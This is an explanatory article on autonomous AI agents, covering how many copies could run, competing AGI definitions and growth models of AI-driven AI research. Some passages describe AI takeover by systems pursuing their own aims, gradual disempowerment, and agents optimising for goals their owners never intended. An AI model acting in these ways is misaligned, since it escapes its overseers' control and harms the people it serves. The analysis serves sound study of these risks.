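# Societal consequences of AI agents that could work autonomously, run companies and design new AI systems

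## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings. Companies already sell agents that write and test software. Several of those companies want to run millions of agents at once that would outdo the best human experts, work without supervision, found and manage firms, and do the research that produces the next generation of AI. Nobody had built such a population by November 2026. People who study or build AI disagree about whether it will come, how soon, and how it would affect society.

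The claim has five parts, and the effect of each depends on the others. An AI system that exceeds top experts in reasoning and strategy, but only answers questions, is an adviser. A person still has to read the advice and act on it, so people's available time limits how much work gets done. Agents that can work unsupervised remove that limit. Until then, having large numbers of agents matters little, because ten million agents that each needed an hour of human checking a day would keep more than a million people busy full time. Agents that run companies have revenue, suppliers and staff, and could buy more compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems) without a person deciding on each purchase.

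Designing new AI would speed up the other changes, because agents could make their successors more skilled and better software would let the same chips run more of them. Otherwise, the skill and number of agents grow only as fast as human researchers and chip factories allow. This ability may also arrive first. Benjamin Todd's *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a view on which AI stays a long way from doing most jobs but becomes very good at coding and AI research, which happen entirely on computers and have fairly measurable results. Daily life would then change little until the systems produced by that research were applied to everything else.

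### From Good's machine to a country of geniuses

The mathematician Irving John Good put forward the core of the argument more than once. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over the problems of science, people would no longer need to work, and the result might be utopia or extermination. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) added that machines that communicate with one another could act as a single machine, whereas a human committee has to rely on speech.

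The best-known version of the claim is in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Eryk Salvaggio's sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes the central passage, which defines such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps getting faster because AI does the research. However, his definition shows only that the machine could design better machines. Each improvement might be smaller than the last, or take more work to find, and progress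 would then level off. Later writers have tried to supply the missing step in Good's argument with measurements.

Good's machine thinks and designs. Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system can also do business. He objected that passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in a text conversation, shows nothing about what a system can do. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes his replacement, in which an AI system receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by devising a product, writing a plan for selling it online, finding manufacturers and listing the item. He expected AI to pass within two years. The test shows whether a plan works with real suppliers and buyers, which a conversation cannot show. But a tenfold return can come from luck,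 so one success among many attempts would prove little.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, emphasises autonomy and the number of copies that can run at once. It describes "powerful AI", a term Amodei prefers to AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It could use every interface available to a person working remotely and complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary. It would have no body, but could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. Amodei summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

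Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In the first essay he had discussed what such a country could do for medicine and economic development. In the second he asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel winner or statesman, appeared somewhere in the world around 2027. The figures illustrate scale but are loose. A single sentence describes the systems as running "hundreds of times faster" than people and as taking ten cognitive actions for each human one. Amodei does not claim that the scenario is certain or even likely. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. He also has a commercial interest in the picture. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market valuation of $1.4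 trillion in November 2026.

### Agents, models and copies

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a large body of text and then trained further. A person gives the agent an instruction, and the model produces a first step, such as a search query, some code or an email. The surrounding software carries out that step and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the task ends. "Unsupervised" means that nobody approves the steps in between.

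The economists Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, use Suleyman's instruction as their example of what developers want agents to handle, and they stress that carrying it out means transacting with others. They also report that the AI company OpenAI divides AI development into five stages. Agents that act for a user over several days are the third stage, and systems that function as entire organisations are the fifth. AI-run companies are therefore a developer's stated goal. Drawing on contract theory, Hadfield and Koh warn that an agent may end up optimising for something its owner never intended, because a developer cannot write down everything the agent should and should not do, just as an employer cannot write a contract that covers every eventuality.

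A trained model is a set of stored numbers, called weights. Anthony Aguirre's *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) notes that there are billions or trillions of them. Training, the process that sets these numbers, is very expensive. A copy is one running instance of the model, created when a computer loads the weights to work on a task. Running a second copy requires only the hardware and no further training, whereas a second surgeon takes about as long to train as the first.

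*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists the advantages that digital systems gain as compute grows. They can take in and put out information faster, think faster, hold more in memory and move from one machine to another. They can also be copied without loss, memory included, so a new instance can start with everything another has experienced. Copies of the same model can pool the raw signals each one learns from. Todd imagines a firm in which every worker is a copy of whoever is best at that role.

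The word "country" is misleading in one respect, because fifty million copies of a model share the same training, whereas fifty million people have had different upbringings. If one copy makes a mistake, the others may well make it too. Salvaggio uses this to object to Good's loop, arguing that improvement needs varied inputs and that instances of one model tend to converge on the same tasks. Developers could train copies into different specialists, as Amodei's definition allows, but whether that would supply enough variety is an open question.

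### AI research and recursive self-improvement

AI research consists of ideas, code, experiments and compute. For example, researchers might think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code for it, and train two small models, one with the change and one without, to see which does better. If the improvement is reliable, the company may use the change in its next big model, which takes much more compute. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents now work on machine learning engineering, low-level code for graphics chips, the search for new algorithms, the software around other agents, and whole projects from first idea to written paper. But this kind of work makes the product more efficient, not the research process.

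Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a laboratory in which people, agents, automated graders and data centres all take part, just as it can through a single program rewriting itself, which is what the name suggests. There is a loop only if the gains from one round increase the capacity for the next, and a growing AI share of the work does not establish that. Anyone who claims recursive self-improvement should therefore specify which steps people still perform.

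The literature is often vague about what "agents that design new AI" means. The phrase can cover anything from help with code to a closed loop, and Good's intelligence explosion would require something close to a closed loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts systems by what they improve and by how far people remain involved. It finds that bounded self-refinement, in which a system revises its own output or learns from data it generated, is already industrial practice. Open-ended self-improvement still runs into limits wherever current evidence can measure it. These limits include compute and the tendency of systems to degrade without an outside check. Genewein and colleagues remark that AI is not an "armchair science". Even a fully automated laboratory would have to wait for training runs and pay for chips and electricity.

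### Why AGI has no agreed definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Other writers define it differently, and more evidence will not resolve their disagreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a survey from two decades earlier that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. In 2023, a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely agreed with the team about what the model did, but disagreed about whether that counted as a sign of AGI.

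Comparing AI with humans is part of the problem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" does not refer to a fixed quantity, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to include or how to combine the results. Commercial interest makes the problem worse. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), many definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and each company tends to build its own product's features into its definition.

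Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several that forecasters rely on, including the psychological approach that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues take in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). Genewein and colleagues define both AGI and a higher level, artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Definition | What a system must do |
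|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Reach the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks |
| "High-level machine intelligence", used in expert surveys | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Perform across ten domains of human cognition, on tests adapted from psychology |
| AGI, OpenAI's Charter, as Aguirre quotes it | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy |
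| "Powerful AI", Amodei | Surpass a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and work alone for weeks |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem |

The agents in the claim fall between AGI and ASI as Genewein and colleagues define them. A single agent at the level of the best experts is well above AGI but short of ASI, though a well-organised population of such agents might qualify as ASI. So a forecast of when AI will match the median person can't be used as a forecast of when these agents will exist, and people who quote such dates often don't say which of the two they mean.

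### Four groups of consequences

The consequences fall into four groups: the speed of technical change, human work, the ownership of firms and wealth, and the control of institutions. Each group depends on different parts of the claim, so any one could occur without the others.

Amodei rejects both the view that the transformation would be instant and the view that extra intelligence would add very little. Cells grow at their own rate, clinical trials take years, and particle physicists have too little data to choose between their many theories. He expects intelligence to find ways around many such limits over time, but never around physical law. Some of the change does not require superhuman agents. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year if present trends in hardware and software continued. Work that only the richest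 laboratories can now afford would then become cheap, even if the best models stopped improving.

The effect on human work depends mainly on whether agents replace people or make them more productive. Good assumed they would replace people. Todd expects wages to boom at first, because the jobs that AI cannot yet do would slow down everything else and employers would pay people more to do them.

Even if people keep their jobs, a handful of firms could come to own most of the economy. Hadfield and Koh take up the old economic question of why one big firm does not produce everything. The usual answers are that people pass on information slowly and that managers have to watch for shirking. Agents may have neither problem, and a firm can copy whatever one agent learns to all its others. If these advantages keep lowering a firm's costs as it grows, markets will tend towards concentration. Even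 then, the argument gives little indication of who would own the winning firm.

Control of institutions refers to who makes their decisions. Amodei distinguishes AI systems that pursue their own aims from obedient systems controlled by a dictator or a rogue company. In an AI takeover, systems of the first kind gain control of society against the wishes of the people in it. Perfect obedience would rule out a takeover, but it would not stop a dictator or rogue company from using AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and argues against building AGI that people cannot control, describes another way people could lose control, called gradual disempowerment. Institutions stop needing human work, and people gradually lose influence over them without any seizure of power. He presents this as a scenario and does not estimate its likelihood.

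### Evidence about something that has not happened

Calculation and theory can show what follows if certain conditions hold. Todd reduces much of the debate over an intelligence explosion to whether doubling the research effort on algorithms at least doubles their quality. Records of past research can suggest an answer, but they cover work done by humans. Genewein and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the difference between how fast AI's help grows and how fast research gets harder. That difference is hard to measure early on, and a small error in it compounds.

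Controlled tests show that a particular system can do a particular task, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Salvaggio notes that benchmarks favour problems whose answers a computer can check, which leaves out much of the judgement in research. Tests of single agents also provide little evidence of how many agents would behave together. Hadfield and Koh warn that slight differences between human and artificial behaviour can grow large once many agents respond to one another, and that few tests of such settings exist.

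Measurements inside AI companies come closest to measuring the loop directly, because AI already assists AI research there. Outsiders can only partly check these measurements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic in November 2026. Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and, according to Salvaggio, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

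Incidents prove that a behaviour can occur outside a planned test, but researchers can't estimate its rate unless they also count the occasions when nothing went wrong. Employment and business records cover the whole economy and do not depend on what AI companies choose to disclose. However, they reflect the effects of systems weaker than the agents discussed here, and only after a delay. Flat employment today is evidence that present AI is not displacing workers on a large scale, but it is very little evidence against a claim about agents that nobody has built.

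Forecasts combine what informed people believe, including things that aren't in any dataset, but every ambiguity in the word AGI carries over to them. They can also be wrong. Suleyman's two-year forecast ran out in 2025, and in January 2026 he was still describing his test as the next big milestone to watch for (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*).

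## How many agents could run at once

The number of agents that a company could run at once depends on its chips and on how much computation its model requires. Outsiders can estimate both, but their estimates of the number of agents vary widely. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) thinks that anywhere from thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of an AI engineer might be feasible. Much of the variation arises because authors make different assumptions about the model and about what one agent does.

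### The basic calculation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Producing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2×10¹¹ operations. The number of copies is then:

copies = usable computing speed ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per agent)

Suppose a company has one million accelerators, the chips that do most AI work. The other inputs are also assumptions:

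- Each accelerator can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at 16-bit precision.
- The company gets useful work out of 20% of that speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.
- The model needs 2×10¹¹ operations per token.
- Each agent produces 50 tokens a second.

Together the accelerators perform 2×10²⁰ useful operations a second. Each agent needs 10¹³, so the company could run about 20 million copies. A million such chips is a small part of the world's stock. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the total in January 2026 was equivalent to 15 million H100 chips (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

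Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) makes a similar calculation. It assumes that 5% to 30% of the chips' speed is usable and that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Using those values in the example changes the answer a great deal.

| Change to the example | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 20 million |
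| 5% of chip speed usable | 5 million |
| 30% of chip speed usable | 30 million |
| 10¹¹ operations per token | 40 million |
| 6×10¹¹ operations per token | 6.7 million |
| 5% usable and 6×10¹¹ operations per token | 1.7 million |

The company also chooses how fast each agent runs. The same chips could run 100 million agents at 10 tokens a second each, but total output would stay at one billion tokens a second. The number of agents therefore means little unless their speed is also given.

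### Memory and long contexts

The formula leaves out memory. An agent's context consists of its instructions, the files it has read and the record of its own steps. The chips keep intermediate results in fast memory to avoid processing all of this again for every new token, and each agent needs its own store. If each accelerator in the example has 100 gigabytes free once the weights are loaded, and one agent's context takes up 20 gigabytes, each accelerator can hold five agents, or five million in all, however fast the chips calculate. Doubling the length of the context halves that number. A larger model needs more operations per token and also leaves less memory free.

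Chips also have to move this data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that each stage of the work takes as long as the slower of two processes, computing or moving data. If a chip reads the whole 20-gigabyte context for every token, an agent producing 50 tokens a second needs one terabyte of data a second. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that, at the end of 2025, all AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory speed of roughly 70 million terabytes a second. That would serve at most 70 million such agents worldwide, whereas the basic formula gives 300 million for 15 million H100s. Some newer models read only part of the stored context at each step, which raises the limit.

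Agents depend heavily on stored context. The Tom's Hardware article *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, come from text the system has already processed. The figure covers only that platform.

Epoch AI now has an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. Li applies it to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold. The index assumes a stored context of 262,000 tokens, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In a check with one real model, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered about half the output that the index predicted. Nvidia describes a different benchmark that counts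 agents directly, with an average context of about 27,000 tokens. A chip could hold far more agents with this shorter context, so the two methods' counts of agents per chip are not comparable.

### Published estimates

One of the best-known estimates comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. Training a model takes vastly more compute than running one copy of it. Karnofsky calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number depends heavily on the size of the training run. If the million accelerators in the example above spent 100 days on training, the same compute would run 5.5 million copies for a year. Reaching 300 million would take a training run about 55 times as large, or copies that need much less compute to run.

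*Counting AGIs* compares several such methods. It quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 words a second. A company might rent far more compute than it used for training, but it would be bidding against rivals for the same chips.

The scenario AI 2027 has fewer but much faster copies. Its *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will be running about one million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking in an hour as 50 million people, using only 6% of the company's compute.

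Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated how many human workers OpenAI's computing power could match in 2025, rather than how many copies of a model it could run. They put the company's output at around 19 trillion tokens a day, based on figures for ChatGPT use and an estimate that it had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by that measure OpenAI's output equals 80 million workers. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and one million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's compute by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

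Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers will have shipped by the end of 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they projected shipments of that memory, calculated how many GB300 chips it could equip, and multiplied by the number of agents per chip. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents, assuming they use the most capable current models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could support about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run.

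There may not be enough paying work for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of this compute served customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million "AI workers" worldwide in early 2026. One of its three methods is to calculate how many agents customers' spending of about $90 billion a year would buy.

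The number could also grow quickly. According to Todd, better algorithms have more than tripled every year the number of models that a given set of chips can run. Three years of such progress in a single year would turn 10 million digital workers into about 270 million. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research institute Forethought, argued in 2025 that the number of human researchers rises slowly, whereas AI research effort grows with the supply of chips, the efficiency of the software and the skill of each copy. Todd reports Forethought's estimate that a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. That would require AI systems that can do the research, and running more copies does not give them that ability.

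Companies run far fewer agents on their own work than these estimates would allow. In September 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform, a figure that excludes its customers' agents and its other internal platforms. In the example above, 30,000 agents would occupy 1,500 accelerators, or 6,000 if memory limited each chip to five agents. Denain and colleagues estimated OpenAI's total stock in 2025 at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, so a shortage of chips alone probably doesn't explain why Anthropic's number is so low. Staff may have had too few tasks to hand out or too little time to check the results, and chips that run internal agents cannot earn money from customers.

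### How copies differ from a human workforce

A new copy of an agent needs no training of its own, so a company can move the same chips from programming to legal work in minutes and shut agents down when there is no work for them.

Copies can also work faster than people. Amodei gives a figure of 10 to 100 times human speed, but says the physical world and other software may respond too slowly for the agents to make full use of it. If a fifth of the time on a job is spent waiting for tests and replies, thinking 50 times faster makes the whole job less than five times faster.

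Copies of an agent can pool their experience through shared notes, or developers can train the next version of the model on the copies' records. Denain and colleagues suggest that millions of agents could pick up missing skills very quickly this way. A false lesson would spread just as fast, so developers would have to decide which records to trust.

Copies of a model are less useful as checks on one another because they share the same training. Suppose a reviewer misses one serious fault in ten. Three reviewers whose mistakes are independent will all miss the same fault one time in a thousand, but three copies that always make the same mistake will still miss it one time in ten. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because their instructions can differ and their output is partly random. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, applied the point to society as a whole when he told Luisa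 Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

### Whether copying removes coordination costs

Large organisations spend much of their effort on hiring, meetings and reports. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in a 2025 essay that a company whose workers and managers were all AI systems could eliminate most of this effort by copying them. The company could copy its best engineer as often as it liked. Copies of a single chief executive would oversee every part of the business and pass what they learned back to a central version.

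Copies with the same training would save some coordination effort, because they need less explanation and a company can change all their instructions at once. But reading still takes compute and time. A million agents writing 50 tokens a second would fill a 262,000-token context in about five thousandths of a second. Even if each agent sent the central executive only 100 tokens a day, a day's reports would fill almost 400 such contexts. The executive would need subordinates to read and summarise them, and summaries lose detail, as they do in human hierarchies. If every agent instead read what every other agent wrote, ten times as many agents would mean a hundred times as much reading.

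Patel's firm would also have a budget. It could give a task to one agent or split the same number of tokens among ten. The ten might finish sooner, but they would use some of their tokens on messages to each other instead of on the task.

Early evidence supports this view. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, finds that parallel agents finish many tasks sooner, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. However, he extrapolates from small experiments to a billion agents and admits that he has less data than he would like. The economist Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, argues that progress could stall even with millions of virtual researchers if nobody finds good ways to divide their work and combine the results. Copying a good engineer doesn't make a problem easier to divide. Patel's argument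 is better supported on the cost of hiring than on the difficulty of coordination.

### Copies and equivalent workers

The 20 million copies in the example would produce about 86 trillion tokens a day. If a human working day equals 240,000 tokens, that is the work of 360 million people. If it equals eight million tokens, the upper end of the range that Denain and colleagues took from software tasks, that is the work of 11 million. The agents and chips are the same in both cases, and neither figure allows for work that someone has to check or redo.

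More copies also add less when other inputs are scarce. Tamay Besiroglu, interviewed by Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away*, says that calling advanced AI an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Li and Bye compare only hours of work and note that the quality of that work varies.

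Any such conversion also assumes that the agents can do the job. People can do many tasks that current AI systems cannot do with any amount of compute, as Denain and colleagues point out, and running 20 million copies instead of one would not help with those tasks.

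## Models of AI systems improving AI systems

Whether AI research done by AI keeps speeding up depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the research gets harder. Economists developed a standard equation for weighing these two effects in human research. Much of the argument over an intelligence explosion is about which numbers to put into that equation.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. For AI software it is:

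dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency. When A doubles, a company can do the same work with half the compute.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises over time, t.
- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to extra effort at any one time. It is usually below 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast.
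- β (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. If β were zero, a fixed team could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research effort to keep growth steady.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling A doubles the research work those chips can do, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes dA/dt proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

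The ratio r, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so researchers can estimate it from records of human research. If efficiency doubled 1.4 times while cumulative effort doubled once, r was 1.4.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, place the threshold between slowing and accelerating progress at the point where each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last. They illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling takes two papers, and therefore two months, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and the 18 papers for the doubling after that take four systems four and a half months, so progress slows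 down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half, so progress speeds up.

### What happens just above and just below the threshold

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.4, then r is 0.8 and each takes about 1.07 times as long. The second doubling therefore takes 3.7 months with the higher λ and 4.3 months with the lower one. That gap would be hard to detect in real data, but it compounds with each further doubling.

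| Doublings | Gain in efficiency | Months needed if r = 1.2 | Months needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 times | 17 | 23 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 30 | 56 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 45 | 167 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion times | 56 | 836 |

With r at 1.2, doubling times shrink by a constant ratio, so even an infinite number of them adds up to a finite total of 4 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 60 months. The equation implies that software efficiency becomes infinite after about five years. That can't happen, because any task needs some minimum amount of computation and a chip can perform only so many operations a second. The equation would also have to hold over an implausibly wide range. By the time a doubling took less than a day, software would be about 10²¹ times as efficient as at the start. The equation must therefore fail at some point, but this calculation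 doesn't show when.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. They guess that this roughly matches the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from all sources, including extra chips. The improvement in their example would also start from systems that could already replace human researchers.

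### Estimates of r

The most relevant data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI compared growth in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson report that Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that systems need to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Its preliminary work suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1 and that a software intelligence explosion, one that needs no extra chips, is plausible.

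These figures count researchers as if they were all equally useful, and the image recognition figure measures the cost of training a system, not the number of copies a company can run. They also come from years when compute was growing fast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to correct for such problems one at a time.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
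|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable models, as well as cheaper ones | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Allow for compute for experiments no longer growing | 3 |
| Allow for researchers no longer having ever larger hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse before full automation | 1.2 |

Their final estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%. Each adjustment is larger than the distance between 1.2 and the threshold. For example, the step to 2.8 uses a multiplier of 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5. The evidence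 is too weak to determine whether r is above or below the threshold.

### How far an explosion could go

Davidson and Houlden also simulate what would follow full automation. They imagine AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. They assume this would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The boost is far smaller than 900-fold because parallel researchers get in each other's way and compute for experiments stays the same.

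To avoid the infinity, they set a limit on software efficiency and lower r a little with every doubling until it reaches zero at that limit. They estimate the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's first 30 years of learning may take the equivalent of 10²⁴ operations, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸. AI training could therefore become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Human learning is itself far from maximally efficient, since people spend little of their lives studying any one subject and skull size limits the brain. Overall, they put the limit between a million and 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency, a range they describe as a massive uncertainty.

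Many simulations with different values gave about a 60% chance that software alone would produce at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce at least ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate from software and extra compute combined, so three years of it equals six years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress could easily be three times as fast over a year and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach. In a version where AI's help builds up gradually before full automation, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%.

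Training new models also takes time, which could slow the cycle. But the probabilities hardly changed when the AI researchers were assumed to use some of their gains to shorten training runs.

A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of the paper objected that many of the inputs behind these percentages are guesses, including some from just five employees of AI companies, and that the formal presentation could make them look like evidence. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for producing precise percentages. For example, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast, whatever r is. The simulations also assume that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe or legal.

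### The compute bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. If millions of AI agents doing research had to share a fixed number of chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results.

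How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With an elasticity of zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute. With a high elasticity, researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Suppose labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5. If L and C are the amounts of labour and compute relative to their starting levels, effective research input is:

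R = 2LC ÷ (L + C)

With compute fixed at its starting level (C = 1), R approaches 2 as L grows, so unlimited labour would at most double effective research input. With an elasticity of 1, R instead equals the square root of L and has no upper limit.

| Labour multiplied by | Research input, elasticity 0.5 | Research input, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 900 | 2.00 | 30 |
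| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Different elasticities give similar results when labour doubles but very different results when it rises 900-fold, so experience with small increases in staff provides little evidence about which elasticity is right. The limit is also very sensitive to the elasticity, and at 0.8 it is 16 instead of 2.

Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1. Even under that assumption, fixed compute weakens the feedback, because only the labour part of research input grows with A. In the worked example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, giving labour half the weight would cut r from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would slow. Their estimate of r already includes a deduction for fixed compute, but that deduction would be far too small if the elasticity were 0.5.

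In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity by looking at how AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative price of the two changed. If companies move strongly towards whichever is cheaper, the inputs are good substitutes. The result depended on how they measured compute. When they used total research compute, labour and compute looked like good substitutes, which would allow an explosion. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two looked like strong complements, which would prevent one. Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes these findings as inconclusive.

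Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. A fixed number of chips could then run more experiments, so C would rise along with A, and the limit would rise too. This works only if researchers can use small experiments to predict what will happen in large models. If they have to test ideas at nearly full size, better algorithms help much less.

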